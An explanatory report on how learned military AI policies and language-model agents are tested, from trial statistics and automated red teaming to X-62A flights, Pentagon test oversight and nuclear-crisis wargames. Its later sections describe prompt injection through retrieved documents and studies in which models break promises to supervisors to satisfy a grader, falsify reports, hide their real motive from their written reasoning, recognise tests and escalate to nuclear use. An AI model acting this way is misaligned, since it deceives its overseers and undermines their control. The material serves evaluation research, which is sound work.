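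In operational evaluation, the people who will use the system operate it on realistic missions against an opposing force that is trying to win. For an interceptor, the result would depend on the ground radar that guides the drone to its target as well as on the policy. Van Hamersveld and colleagues write that the radar's error is typically a few hundred metres. At that distance the simulated camera detects the target in fewer than one frame in five, so a slow radar crew could make a good policy look ineffective. The published trials are research flights and do not include this stage.

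Developers often train policies in less detailed simulators, so a policy may first have to transfer to the military customer's simulator before any aircraft is involved. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) lists this transfer among the field's technical challenges, especially when the two simulators differ a lot.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a policy completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

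(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. So 300 clean trials support the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, but no stronger claim. Showing that a policy fails less than once in 100,000 missions would take about 300,000 clean trials.

A test that allows no failures can also reject good policies. A policy that fails once in 1,000 trials has a tenth of the failure rate allowed by the 1% standard, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. If the testers run about 475 trials and allow one failure, a pass still supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and the good policy's chance of being rejected drops to about 8%. Testers have to choose the number of trials and permitted failures before they start, because a team that keeps running trials until the results meet the standard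 will nearly always get a pass.

The trials must also be independent. If 300 runs took place on 30 afternoons and the weather largely decided the result, the evidence is closer to that from 30 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%. The 3/n rule applies only to the conditions tested, so 300 successes in a simulator support a limit on the failure rate in the simulator, not in the field.

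### More conditions than tests

*Training Intelligent Red Team Agents Via Reinforcement Deep Learning* (Ballard, 2022), a Naval Postgraduate School study, varied ten factors in a small simulated battle. Some described the battle, such as the width of the map and the size of each team, and others described the training. Each factor had two settings, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and running 300 trials of each would take 307,200 runs. Three settings each would give 59,049 combinations, and a real mission has far more than ten conditions that matter.

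One response is to cover combinations of a few conditions at a time, on the assumption that most failures depend on just one or two. For ten conditions with two settings each, six tests are enough to include every combination of settings for any two conditions. In one test, every condition takes its first setting. In the other five, each condition takes its second setting three times, and no two conditions do so in the same three tests. This works for ten conditions because there are ten ways to choose three tests out of five.

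A coverage measure gives the share of possible combinations that the tests included. The six tests cover all 180 pairs of settings but only 0.6% of the full combinations, so readers need to know what the testers counted to interpret a report of "100% coverage". Any three conditions have eight combinations, so six tests must miss at least two of them, and a policy that fails only when night, rain and jamming occur together could pass all six. Coverage also doesn't measure how often the policy fails, since six clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 39%, and it doesn't fall when testers leave a condition off their list.

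Testers can also draw scenarios at random, in proportion to how often they expect them in service. The 3/n rule then applies to missions as a whole, but rare conditions get few trials. If one mission in 50 involves jamming, 300 random trials will include about six with jamming, and even if all six succeed, the failure rate under jamming could again be 39%. Testers who expect jamming to matter can run 150 of the 300 trials under it. If all 300 succeed, the upper limit on the failure rate under jamming falls to 2%, while the limit for ordinary missions rises from 1% to 2%.

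### Testing by search

Sampling finds common failures, but an enemy will look for rare ones. Testers can look for them too, by having a computer search for an opponent that beats the policy. Red teams, groups who play the attacker, have long done this by hand. *Analysis of Key Installation Protection using Computerized Red Teaming* (Ranjeet, Hingston and colleagues, 2011) traces the automated version to a 2003 proposal by Upton and McDonald to evolve attackers in a simulator. Researchers at Singapore's DSO National Laboratories and Nanyang Technological University developed it into a framework called Automated Red Teaming. In an urban operations experiment, the framework raised the Red force's survivability by 27% by changing only its behaviour settings.

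Ranjeet and colleagues describe a search of this kind in detail. Three Blue boats patrol a coast along fixed routes and chase any Red boat that comes within range of their sensors. Two to five unarmed Red boats try to reach land. A list of numbers sets Red's behaviour, including its speed and how strongly each boat is drawn to or repelled by Blue boats and its own companions. The search evolves these numbers with the score

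fitness = S × N² − C + N

where S is the share of simulated battles in which at least one boat lands, N is the number of Red boats and C is the average number lost. Each search tried 20 sets of numbers over 50 generations and ran each set 20 times, which makes 20,000 battles.

With five boats the highest possible score is 25 − 0 + 5 = 30, and the search reliably came close to it, so the patrol plan almost never stopped a group of five. With two boats the highest possible score is 6, and the searches ended between 5 and 6. Two boats went round the patrol, while three used one boat as a decoy so that the others could slip past. A planner who had tested the patrol only against boats heading straight for the shore might have thought it sound.

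Ranjeet and colleagues found that larger groups moved from going round the patrol towards confronting it. The scoring formula may be part of the reason. Each lost boat loses the group 1 point whatever its size, but success earns 25 points for a group of five and 4 points for a pair. Five boats therefore gain from sacrificing one if this raises the chance of landing by more than 4 percentage points, while a pair needs a rise of more than 25. The search shows what Red can do if it values its boats this way, but a real attacker may value them differently.

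A search that returns only its best attack also shows Blue only one weakness to fix. Upton, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *Invoking “ARTeMIS”*, describe a search that returns varied solutions and favours those that still work when conditions change unexpectedly. They demonstrated it from the defender's side, on drones hunting mobile missile launchers that threaten a convoy. The search produced 26 alternatives with different balances of cost and captures. More recent work makes both sides adapt. In a 2026 air-defence study by Raj, McKendrick and colleagues, each defence plan had to face attacks evolved to defeat earlier plans.

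Searches find failures but don't measure how often they would occur in service. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to a search's runs, because the program chooses each run based on the result of the last. If a search finds nothing, the policy may be robust or the search may have been weak. A sensible check is to plant a known weakness in a policy and see whether the search finds it.

An opponent can also tamper with what the policy observes. Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, tested learned commanders in StarCraft II, including one for the TigerClaw mission, running 100 simulated battles at each setting. In most cases, changes to the input small enough to escape notice sharply reduced the commander's score. Units moved back and forth in place or went to parts of the map with no enemy in them. The simulated attacker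 knew the network's weights and could alter its input, which a real enemy might not manage, so the results are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

The commanders that best resisted interference had trained less and scored lower without it. Choosing the policy with the highest score in clean tests could therefore mean choosing a more fragile one. Dabholkar and colleagues tested too few agents to establish this as a rule, but the result is a good reason to include corrupted inputs in the trials used to select a policy.

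### From AlphaDogfight to the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which began in 2019, is the fullest public case of a learned policy moving through these stages. Its original plan was to develop agents in simulation, fly them on small drones and then move to full-size aircraft such as the F-16. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulated contest that came first, which was meant to test whether a learned policy could fight at close range at all.

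The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and a set of increasingly strong opponents for eight competing teams. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level. Others recognised the state of the fight and responded with a scripted manoeuvre. The strongest learned by self-play, in which the newest version trains against a store of earlier ones. The software picked skilled earlier versions more often than weak ones, and added a new version to the store once it won often enough. According to DeMay and colleagues, varied opponents are necessary to prevent overfitting, in which a policy learns to beat one particular opponent and little else.

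Johns Hopkins APL reported that an agent from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in the final in August 2020. At 95% confidence, five straight wins rule out an even contest but are compatible with the agent winning only 55% of its fights against that pilot. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* adds that both aircraft were open-source models of the F-16 and that the agent had perfect information about both, which no real fighter has.

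DARPA then skipped the small drones and went directly to the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later carried the Guardrails safety tests. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, in December 2022. Agents from four developers flew the aircraft against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, while a safety pilot was ready to take over. The programme manager reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he considered normal. The announcement does not specify the differences, so outsiders cannot tell whether they concerned the aircraft's handling, its sensors or the agents' tactics.

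Engineers often changed the software on the X-62A. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that they could switch algorithms on board in minutes, so pilots sometimes completed tests for two different programmes within hours. According to Defense News (2024), the team learned to adapt the AI software quickly and upload it, sometimes while the jet was in the air. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023.

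In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense, the aircraft never broke human norms for safe flight.

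Officials declined to say how often the AI won. They told reporters that the flights were meant to show that they could test such agents safely, and the flights are much better evidence of that than of the agents' reliability. Even if one unchanged policy had flown 21 times without a failure, its true failure rate could still be 13%. These flights tested several agents, and the software kept changing, so no single version has a record nearly that long.

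Two further test programmes followed in April 2026. In one, HAVE HEAT, agents flew 27 intercepts in eight flights, using an infrared sensor pod to track a live T-38 jet (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) presents this as a move from simulated target data to real sensor data, which removes part of the advantage that the AlphaDogfight agents had. The company does not describe the T-38 trying to evade or jam, and it does not give the number of attempts. Even if there were only 27 attempts and all succeeded, the true failure rate could still be about 10%.

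The parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put an outside developer's agent on the aircraft and tested rules that keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users, according to the Test Pilot School's announcement (EIN Presswire, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that the Air Force has also begun tests on other F-16s that AI agents can fly. All of these are flight tests, not operational evaluations.

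### Why the evidence ages

Test results for a learned policy go out of date faster than a bridge's load test, partly because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which a policy was trained or tested and those it meets in use. Suppose a policy has 300 clean trials, which show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. A year later, one mission in ten involves a new kind of jamming that the trials did not include. The policy may cope well with the jamming, but the trials provide no evidence of that, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

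Unlike weather and terrain, an enemy changes in response to the policy. Ballard's study imitated this in three stages. It trained a Blue team against a stationary opponent, trained a Red team to beat that Blue team, and then altered Blue's strategy and let the two fight again. Ballard compared three learning algorithms. Red's average training time did not differ significantly between them, but the choice of algorithm significantly affected how often Red won after Blue changed. A test against the original Blue would have missed this difference. The battles had only two or five units a side, so the ranking of the algorithms may not carry over to larger battles, but the procedure would.

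Developers can retrain a policy to keep up with the enemy, but the new policy has no test record. On the X-62A, 27 intercepts took eight flights. At that rate, 300 intercepts would take about 89 flights, and the count would start again after every retraining. Commanders may therefore have to choose between a well-tested older policy and a newer one that fits the current enemy.

Simulated tests are quicker to repeat, but repeated testing gives a flawed policy more chances to pass by luck. Suppose developers retrain a policy ten times and put each version through a 300-trial test that allows no failures. Even if every version has a true failure rate of 1%, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes and is fielded is about 40%. Using the same 300 scenarios each time increases the risk, because the developers learn what the test contains and adjust the training to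 it. Testers can guard against both problems by keeping some scenarios secret and giving the chosen version one final test on them.

Some of the old evidence still applies after retraining. Engineers can replay recorded situations through the old and new versions and concentrate new trials on those where their decisions differ. The safety proof for a separate run-time monitor also still holds, provided the vehicle and the monitor's assumptions stay the same.

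### Who does the testing

Repeated testing needs people, and the US office that oversees it has shrunk. The armed services have their own test teams, but the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a post Congress created in 1983, oversees the testing of major programmes and reports to Congress. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office reduced to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. In the order, Hegseth called some of its functions redundant and said the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

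Counts of the earlier staff differ. Military Times reported 82 civilians and 12 military personnel in 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later counted 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By September 2025 the number of staff had recovered to 45.

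The GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff of the Pentagon's testing office told auditors they had more programmes to cover, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that the office closed its directorate for emerging technologies and lacks expertise in electronic warfare, which testers need to judge how jamming affects a learned policy's inputs. The GAO identified a risk but no case of a faulty weapon reaching troops.

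The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, and others had merged or ended. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons, and staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid realistic testing. The GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee such programmes.

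A separate GAO report made 13 recommendations on how the Pentagon tests weapons. They include involving testers in planning a purchase, testing in repeated rounds, and using digital twins, which are computer models of particular real systems. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. Testing in repeated rounds would suit learned policies well, since each new version needs new evidence, but it would also require more testers.

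Congress has defended the office, praising its work in a non-binding statement that accompanied an $839 billion defence spending bill, according to Capaccio of Bloomberg News. But the office has moved its annual reports, including years of previously public material, behind a login that requires a Defense Department access card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A department official explained that adversaries could use AI tools to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That is a reasonable worry, but it leaves outsiders who want to know how a learned policy performed with little besides announcements from the developers and the services that want to use it.

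## What changes when the policy is a language-model agent?

The learned commander in TigerClaw received 17 numbers and chose among twelve actions, so its testers at least knew everything that could go in and come out. Armed forces are now buying software whose inputs and outputs are not limited in this way. A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to continue a text. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop. The model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then writes its next step. A surrounding program carries out the step, such as a database search or a message to another program, and adds the result to the record.

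A language-model agent is still a policy π(a | o), but the observation and the action are now mostly text, and the goal is part of the observation. An officer can ask for different behaviour by typing a different instruction, whereas TigerClaw's developers would have had to change the reward and train again. The agent also influences what it observes, because it picks the sources and tools it uses. It keeps notes between sessions, so two copies of the same model can behave differently after a week of use. It can also give parts of a task to other agents.

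### The Agent Network

The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, unveiled a system of this kind on 25 June 2026, according to the news site MeriTalk. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department is developing the system with its Pacific, Southern and European commands, building on Palantir's work for the Maven Smart System, which US forces already use.

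*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that Maven marks possible targets in satellite and drone video. A user can select one, compare the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike on the same screen. Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May 2026 that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets within weeks. This testimony from the official responsible for the programme is evidence of operational use, but a count of strikes does not show how many targets the software had identified correctly.

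The announcement promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for the Agent Network itself but gives no results. It states that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. But an agent that chooses which reports to search and which options to show influences the decision before the commander sees anything.

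### What established tests take for granted

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing methods can back up such promises. They extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly from US, British and NATO bodies, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They then worked out what the methods presuppose about the system under test. This gave eight assumptions in four groups, all of which agents weaken:

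| Group | What the tests assume | What an agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Composes new actions, so that a whole sequence of steps may be right or wrong |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs in advance | Chooses what to look up during the task |
| Specifiability | The connected systems stay the same | Gains tools and helper agents after certification |
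| Stability | Repeated runs are independent samples of one process | Builds each step on the last, and may carry memory between runs |
| Stability | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Changes its behaviour through memory while the software version stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Sets its own subgoals and reorders them |
| Composability | Tested parts remain a guide to the assembled system | Exchanges free text with other agents, which no specification fixes |
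| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and intervene in time | Acts quickly, opaquely and in changing ways |

Richard and colleagues illustrate the problem with classes by imagining an agent that proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between two support areas. The other moves the unit screening the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both under "reassign a unit", test one and assume the other is equally safe.

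Instructions and data both reach a language model as text, so the model may follow an instruction that an enemy has planted in a document the agent retrieves. Checking that the document has the right format would not catch this.

The paper's evidence on composability includes a 2024 experiment in which an attacker combined two models that had each seemed safe. The combination produced unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment shows that test results for individual models may not hold when the models are combined, though it involved deliberate misuse and did not test planning.

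For a language-model agent, the weak point of an assurance case is the argument, the structured reasoning that links claims about the system to the evidence for them. Even if the agent passes every test and the results are accurate, they may give little reason to expect the same behaviour in service.

### A planning agent from objective to approval

In one of the paper's five command scenarios, a system drafts campaign plans. Commanders give it an objective, and a lead agent, the orchestrator, assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three subagents and merges their answers into courses of action. The system remembers its earlier plans and revises them without being asked when the situation changes. The details below are invented, but the kinds of failure come from the paper.

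Suppose two staffs enter the same data and the same objective, to take a port within ten days, and receive different plans, though neither has made a mistake. If the orchestrator takes 20 steps, each with a 5% chance of going differently from the previous run, two runs follow the same path only 36% of the time. The staffs can judge each plan on its merits, but to judge the planner they would need to know how widely its plans vary.

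One staff goes ahead with a plan produced by an orchestrator and its subagents. The supply subagent has found enough fuel for a brigade that leaves on day three. The strike subagent has timed its attacks for a brigade that leaves on day two, and the collection subagent has sent its drones to a road the brigade will not use. Each answer is sound on its own assumptions, so testing each subagent separately would find nothing wrong. Supply and strike officers might once have noticed the conflict while talking to each other, but the orchestrator has replaced that conversation.

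On day four a report arrives that a bridge is down. The orchestrator changes the route, but the supply subagent relies on an old summary in its memory and still sends fuel trucks over the bridge. The software version hasn't changed, so no rule requires anyone to repeat the tests. The orchestrator then makes an enemy missile battery the priority and moves the port to second place. This could be a sensible response to new intelligence or a misreading of what the commander wanted, and the revised plan would look the same in either case. The commander receives the plan and has an hour to approve it.

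Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim that such a system is reliable. They propose ten narrower claims that might be supportable if the methods mature. Applied to the planning system, they would look roughly like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence for the planning system |
|---|---|
| Bounded mission: people rely on the agent only in a stated role and context | It drafts options for this kind of campaign from listed sources and issues no orders |
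| Correct path: testers can recognise bad steps behind a good-looking answer | Reviewers trace each fuel figure in the plan to its source |
| Executable constraints: software checks grave actions against rules | A separate program blocks any order without an officer's authorisation |
| Discrimination: testers can tell real change from normal variation | Repeated runs from one frozen memory show how much plans usually differ |
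| Diagnosis: testers can find the cause of a change and judge it | They remove one remembered report and run the planner again |
| Correction: a fix reaches everything that depends on the error | The bridge report reaches all three subagents before the next plan |
| Composition: testers can measure how the whole departs from its parts | They compare the merged plans with what tests of each subagent predicted |
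| Interfaces: testers can observe and probe messages between agents | They distort a message and record what the receiving agent does |
| Attribution and propagation: testers can trace errors to their origin | They plant a wrong departure date and follow it through the system |
| Emergence: testers can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group | They watch for subagents that satisfy the orchestrator's checks with useless plans |

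Some of this evidence can come only from use, so somebody has to keep renewing the decision to field an agent. One proposal is to give test results an expiry date and make a named person or office responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

Richard and colleagues derive no claims for supervisability. Such claims would require experiments with human operators, which their collection of practices does not cover, and a measured baseline of the system's behaviour, without which nobody can tell whether operators trust it too much. The Agent Network's main safeguard is a commander in charge of every decision, so it depends on the assumptions about supervisability that they leave unassessed. They do warn that officers who approve almost every recommendation have in effect handed over the decision, and they advise recording when officers refuse and why.

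The paper also leaves the fielding authority to decide how much variation or error is acceptable. It infers the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and tests, without running experiments. Many of the methods it suggests come from preprints, and nobody has tried them in a command post. Classified programmes may already have solved problems that look open in public documents.

### Instructions and training rewards

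Unlike a scoring formula, an instruction to a planning agent, such as "take the port and keep losses low", has no numerical weight on losses that a reader could change to see which plan would then be chosen. Staff could estimate how the agent trades losses against its other goals by offering it pairs of plans with different losses and noting where its preference switches, though inconsistent answers would make the estimate less precise.

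Developers do train the model with rewards, but earlier and on other tasks. After the model has learned to continue text, they train it by reinforcement learning on problems such as writing code, and an automatic grader scores its work. The model may learn to do what the user intends, or to produce whatever the grader scores highly. These two policies look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

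Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of each of several snapshots from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who demand honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

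In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish a coding task. The researchers ran about 300 trials per condition:

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the documents had the grader rewarding completion | Broke the promise when they had the grader rewarding honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

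The late snapshot's behaviour depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. Because later snapshots might just be better at absorbing documents, the team also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over the training run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, company leaders and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed comparatively little when the documents set any two of these other parties against each other.

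This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model depart from its instructions, but the snapshots had received no safety training, and the tests involved computer code. The effect also varies in size between models. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points, while the same comparison for Kimi K2.5 showed a rise from 2 to 15. For a planning agent, the worrying case is an objective that the available forces cannot achieve. A model that has learned to value finished work might deliver a complete plan instead of reporting that no plan can achieve the objective.

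### Plans with more casualties

An early test of a language model as a planner used a version of the TigerClaw mission in StarCraft II. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo the mission, the terrain, a list of all units and excerpts of doctrine. Within seconds, the model returned a plan with one order for each unit. The best previous learned policy for this mission had trained on 112,000 simulated battles.

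The score added 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracted 10 for each friendly unit lost or retreating over a bridge. On average, COA-GPT's plans scored higher than the learned policies, and after two rounds of human comments its best version scored within 3.4% of an expert player. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units on average than any learned policy or the expert, while destroying about as many enemy units as the learned policies.

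Goecks and Waytowich suggest that the cause was coarse control, since each unit kept its opening order for the whole battle while the other players could react. The instructions may also have contributed. The planner's mission was to cross the river, destroy all hostile forces and seize the objective, with no mention of friendly losses. Only a general template included an instruction to balance cost and risk against advantage. The experiment didn't vary either factor, so their effects can't be separated.

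The 50 rollouts also came from only five plans, each run ten times in a mostly deterministic game, so they are closer to five independent results than to 50. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, and these casualty figures are a poor guide to the performance of the COA-GPT that soldiers tried at Fort Irwin in 2026.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) also studied how readily newer models escalate, by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns.

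In 95% of the games, at least one side passed the threshold Payne labels tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It lost all four open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It passed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the scenarios' storylines may explain part of the change.

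The rules of the game also favoured escalation. When the two sides chose different levels, the side with the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The models saw only descriptions of the options, not their numerical levels, but they could see the results of earlier turns. They may therefore have learned to escalate in order to win, much as Eurisko found the fleet that Traveller's rules favoured. The 95% figure may also overstate actual use, because the ladder places threats of strategic attack above tactical strikes, so a game that reached such a threat without a strike would still have passed the threshold.

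*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire instead of a game. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team varied the wording and the country receiving advice to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times. On the escalation questions, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

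GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and in Payne's it passed the tactical threshold in 64% of its games. Part of the contrast comes from the length of his games, which averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each independent decision would use them at least once in 28% of such games. If threats also counted, a rate of 8% per decision would produce at least one use or threat in 74% of games. The two studies may therefore conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures.

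The questionnaire's clearest result is that the models answered inconsistently. All five answers to an escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. A staff that asked only once could not tell whether the model would give the same answer again. Gemini's answers agreed most often, on 72% of escalation prompts, but Gemini also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

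The country a model advised affected its nuclear choices more than the wording of the prompt did. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences between countries bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines.

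It is uncertain whether these results predict the advice models would give in a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues state that their format does not approximate real use, and they have no human answers for comparison. The answer options left out steps such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. Payne's models played leaders trying to win, whereas a staff would normally ask a model for several options and then argue about them.

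A model may also recognise an exercise as a test and choose what it expects the evaluators to want. Højmark and colleagues print transcripts, selected as examples, in which models do both. An armed force should therefore test the system it intends to use, with its own instructions, documents and tools, on questions like those its staff will ask. The published studies are most useful for deciding what to vary in that test, such as deadlines, the country and the number of repetitions.

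### Does the written reasoning predict the act?

Unlike a control network, a language model can write out its reasoning before it acts, and that reasoning might explain the action. Payne designed his game partly to test this. His models wrote their assessment and forecast before choosing an action, so those texts could not be excuses invented afterwards, though a model can still act differently from what it wrote.

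Payne found mixed evidence on whether a model's written reasoning matches its actions. Claude described a limit short of all-out war and never crossed it. But in the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 described its worsening position accurately and kept choosing restraint. In another game, Claude acknowledged that it "may be under-weighing the risks" of escalation and threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn.

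Public announcements predicted actions less well than private reasoning did. At low levels of escalation, Claude's action matched its announced intention 84% of the time, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. An observer who learned to trust Claude's statements early in a crisis would have underestimated how far it would go later, although its private notes sometimes explained the difference.

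A model's written reasoning can also leave out what drives its actions. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two snapshots of o3 wrote about their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, therefore, the model aimed its final action at the grader without mentioning it, and a search of the written reasoning alone would have missed those cases.

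Plausible reasoning can mislead reviewers as well. Some testers use a second language model to judge an agent's record. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewriting an agent's reasoning without changing its actions raised such judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Reviewers should therefore score the actions before reading the reasoning.

Written reasoning is still a useful source of hypotheses to test. In a sample from Jensen and colleagues' questionnaire, a quarter of the answers advising China referred to its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A tester could add a sentence stating that China had dropped the policy and ask again. If the recommendations stayed the same, the policy probably was not the reason for them.

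### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for reasoning that a model does not write down. As the model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. To build a probe, researchers collect activations from texts where an idea is present and texts where it is absent, then fit a simple formula that distinguishes the two sets. They then apply the formula to activations from new text to estimate whether the model is representing the idea, even if the idea never appears in its written reasoning.

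Højmark and colleagues summarise two results that Anthropic published in 2026. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. For Claude Fable 5, probes found that the model had different internal representations for tasks that were easy to cheat on and tasks that were harder to cheat on, and the difference grew during training. When researchers changed the activations to weaken the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was influencing what it did.

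This goes further than researchers' plots of the inner layers of control networks, because the intervention tests for causation. But the 5% is hard to check, since those cases have no written sign to compare against. A probe also detects only the idea its builders looked for, and it may respond to something that usually accompanies that idea. To catch a planning agent that has misread a commander's intent, somebody would first need many correctly labelled examples of such misreadings.

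Probes also require access to the model's activations. An armed force that uses a commercial model only through the developer's service would normally see only the text, so it would have to negotiate for that access or rely on the developer's own monitoring.

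## What do military rules and the law require?

A military force must decide whether to use a policy even if it cannot inspect how the policy works. International humanitarian law, the law on conduct in armed conflict, governs that decision whatever the technology, and national directives add their own rules. Most of these texts require people to foresee what a weapon will do, but few explain how to do so.

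### What an attacker has to foresee

The law requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out these duties, which also bind states outside the treaty as customary law. Each duty requires knowledge about the particular attack, which a policy's average performance does not provide.

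Suppose a policy attacks 98% of the military vehicles it meets and, by mistake, 2% of the civilian ones. In a column of 95 military and 5 civilian vehicles, it would attack about 93 military vehicles and 0.1 civilian ones on average. On a road with 5 military and 95 civilian vehicles, it would attack an average of 4.9 military and 1.9 civilian ones, so 28% of the vehicles it attacked would be civilian. Because the policy's error rates are the same in both places, a commander judging whether it can distinguish well enough also has to know the proportions of military and civilian vehicles where it will be used.

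The rule on proportionality prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose a policy harmed an average of 0.1 civilians per strike in 1,000 trials. If 900 trials were in open country and averaged 0.01, the other 100, in towns, must have averaged 0.91. A commander who used the overall average to plan a strike in a town would expect about a ninth of the harm. The average for towns has a similar problem, because it combines strikes on market days with strikes at night.

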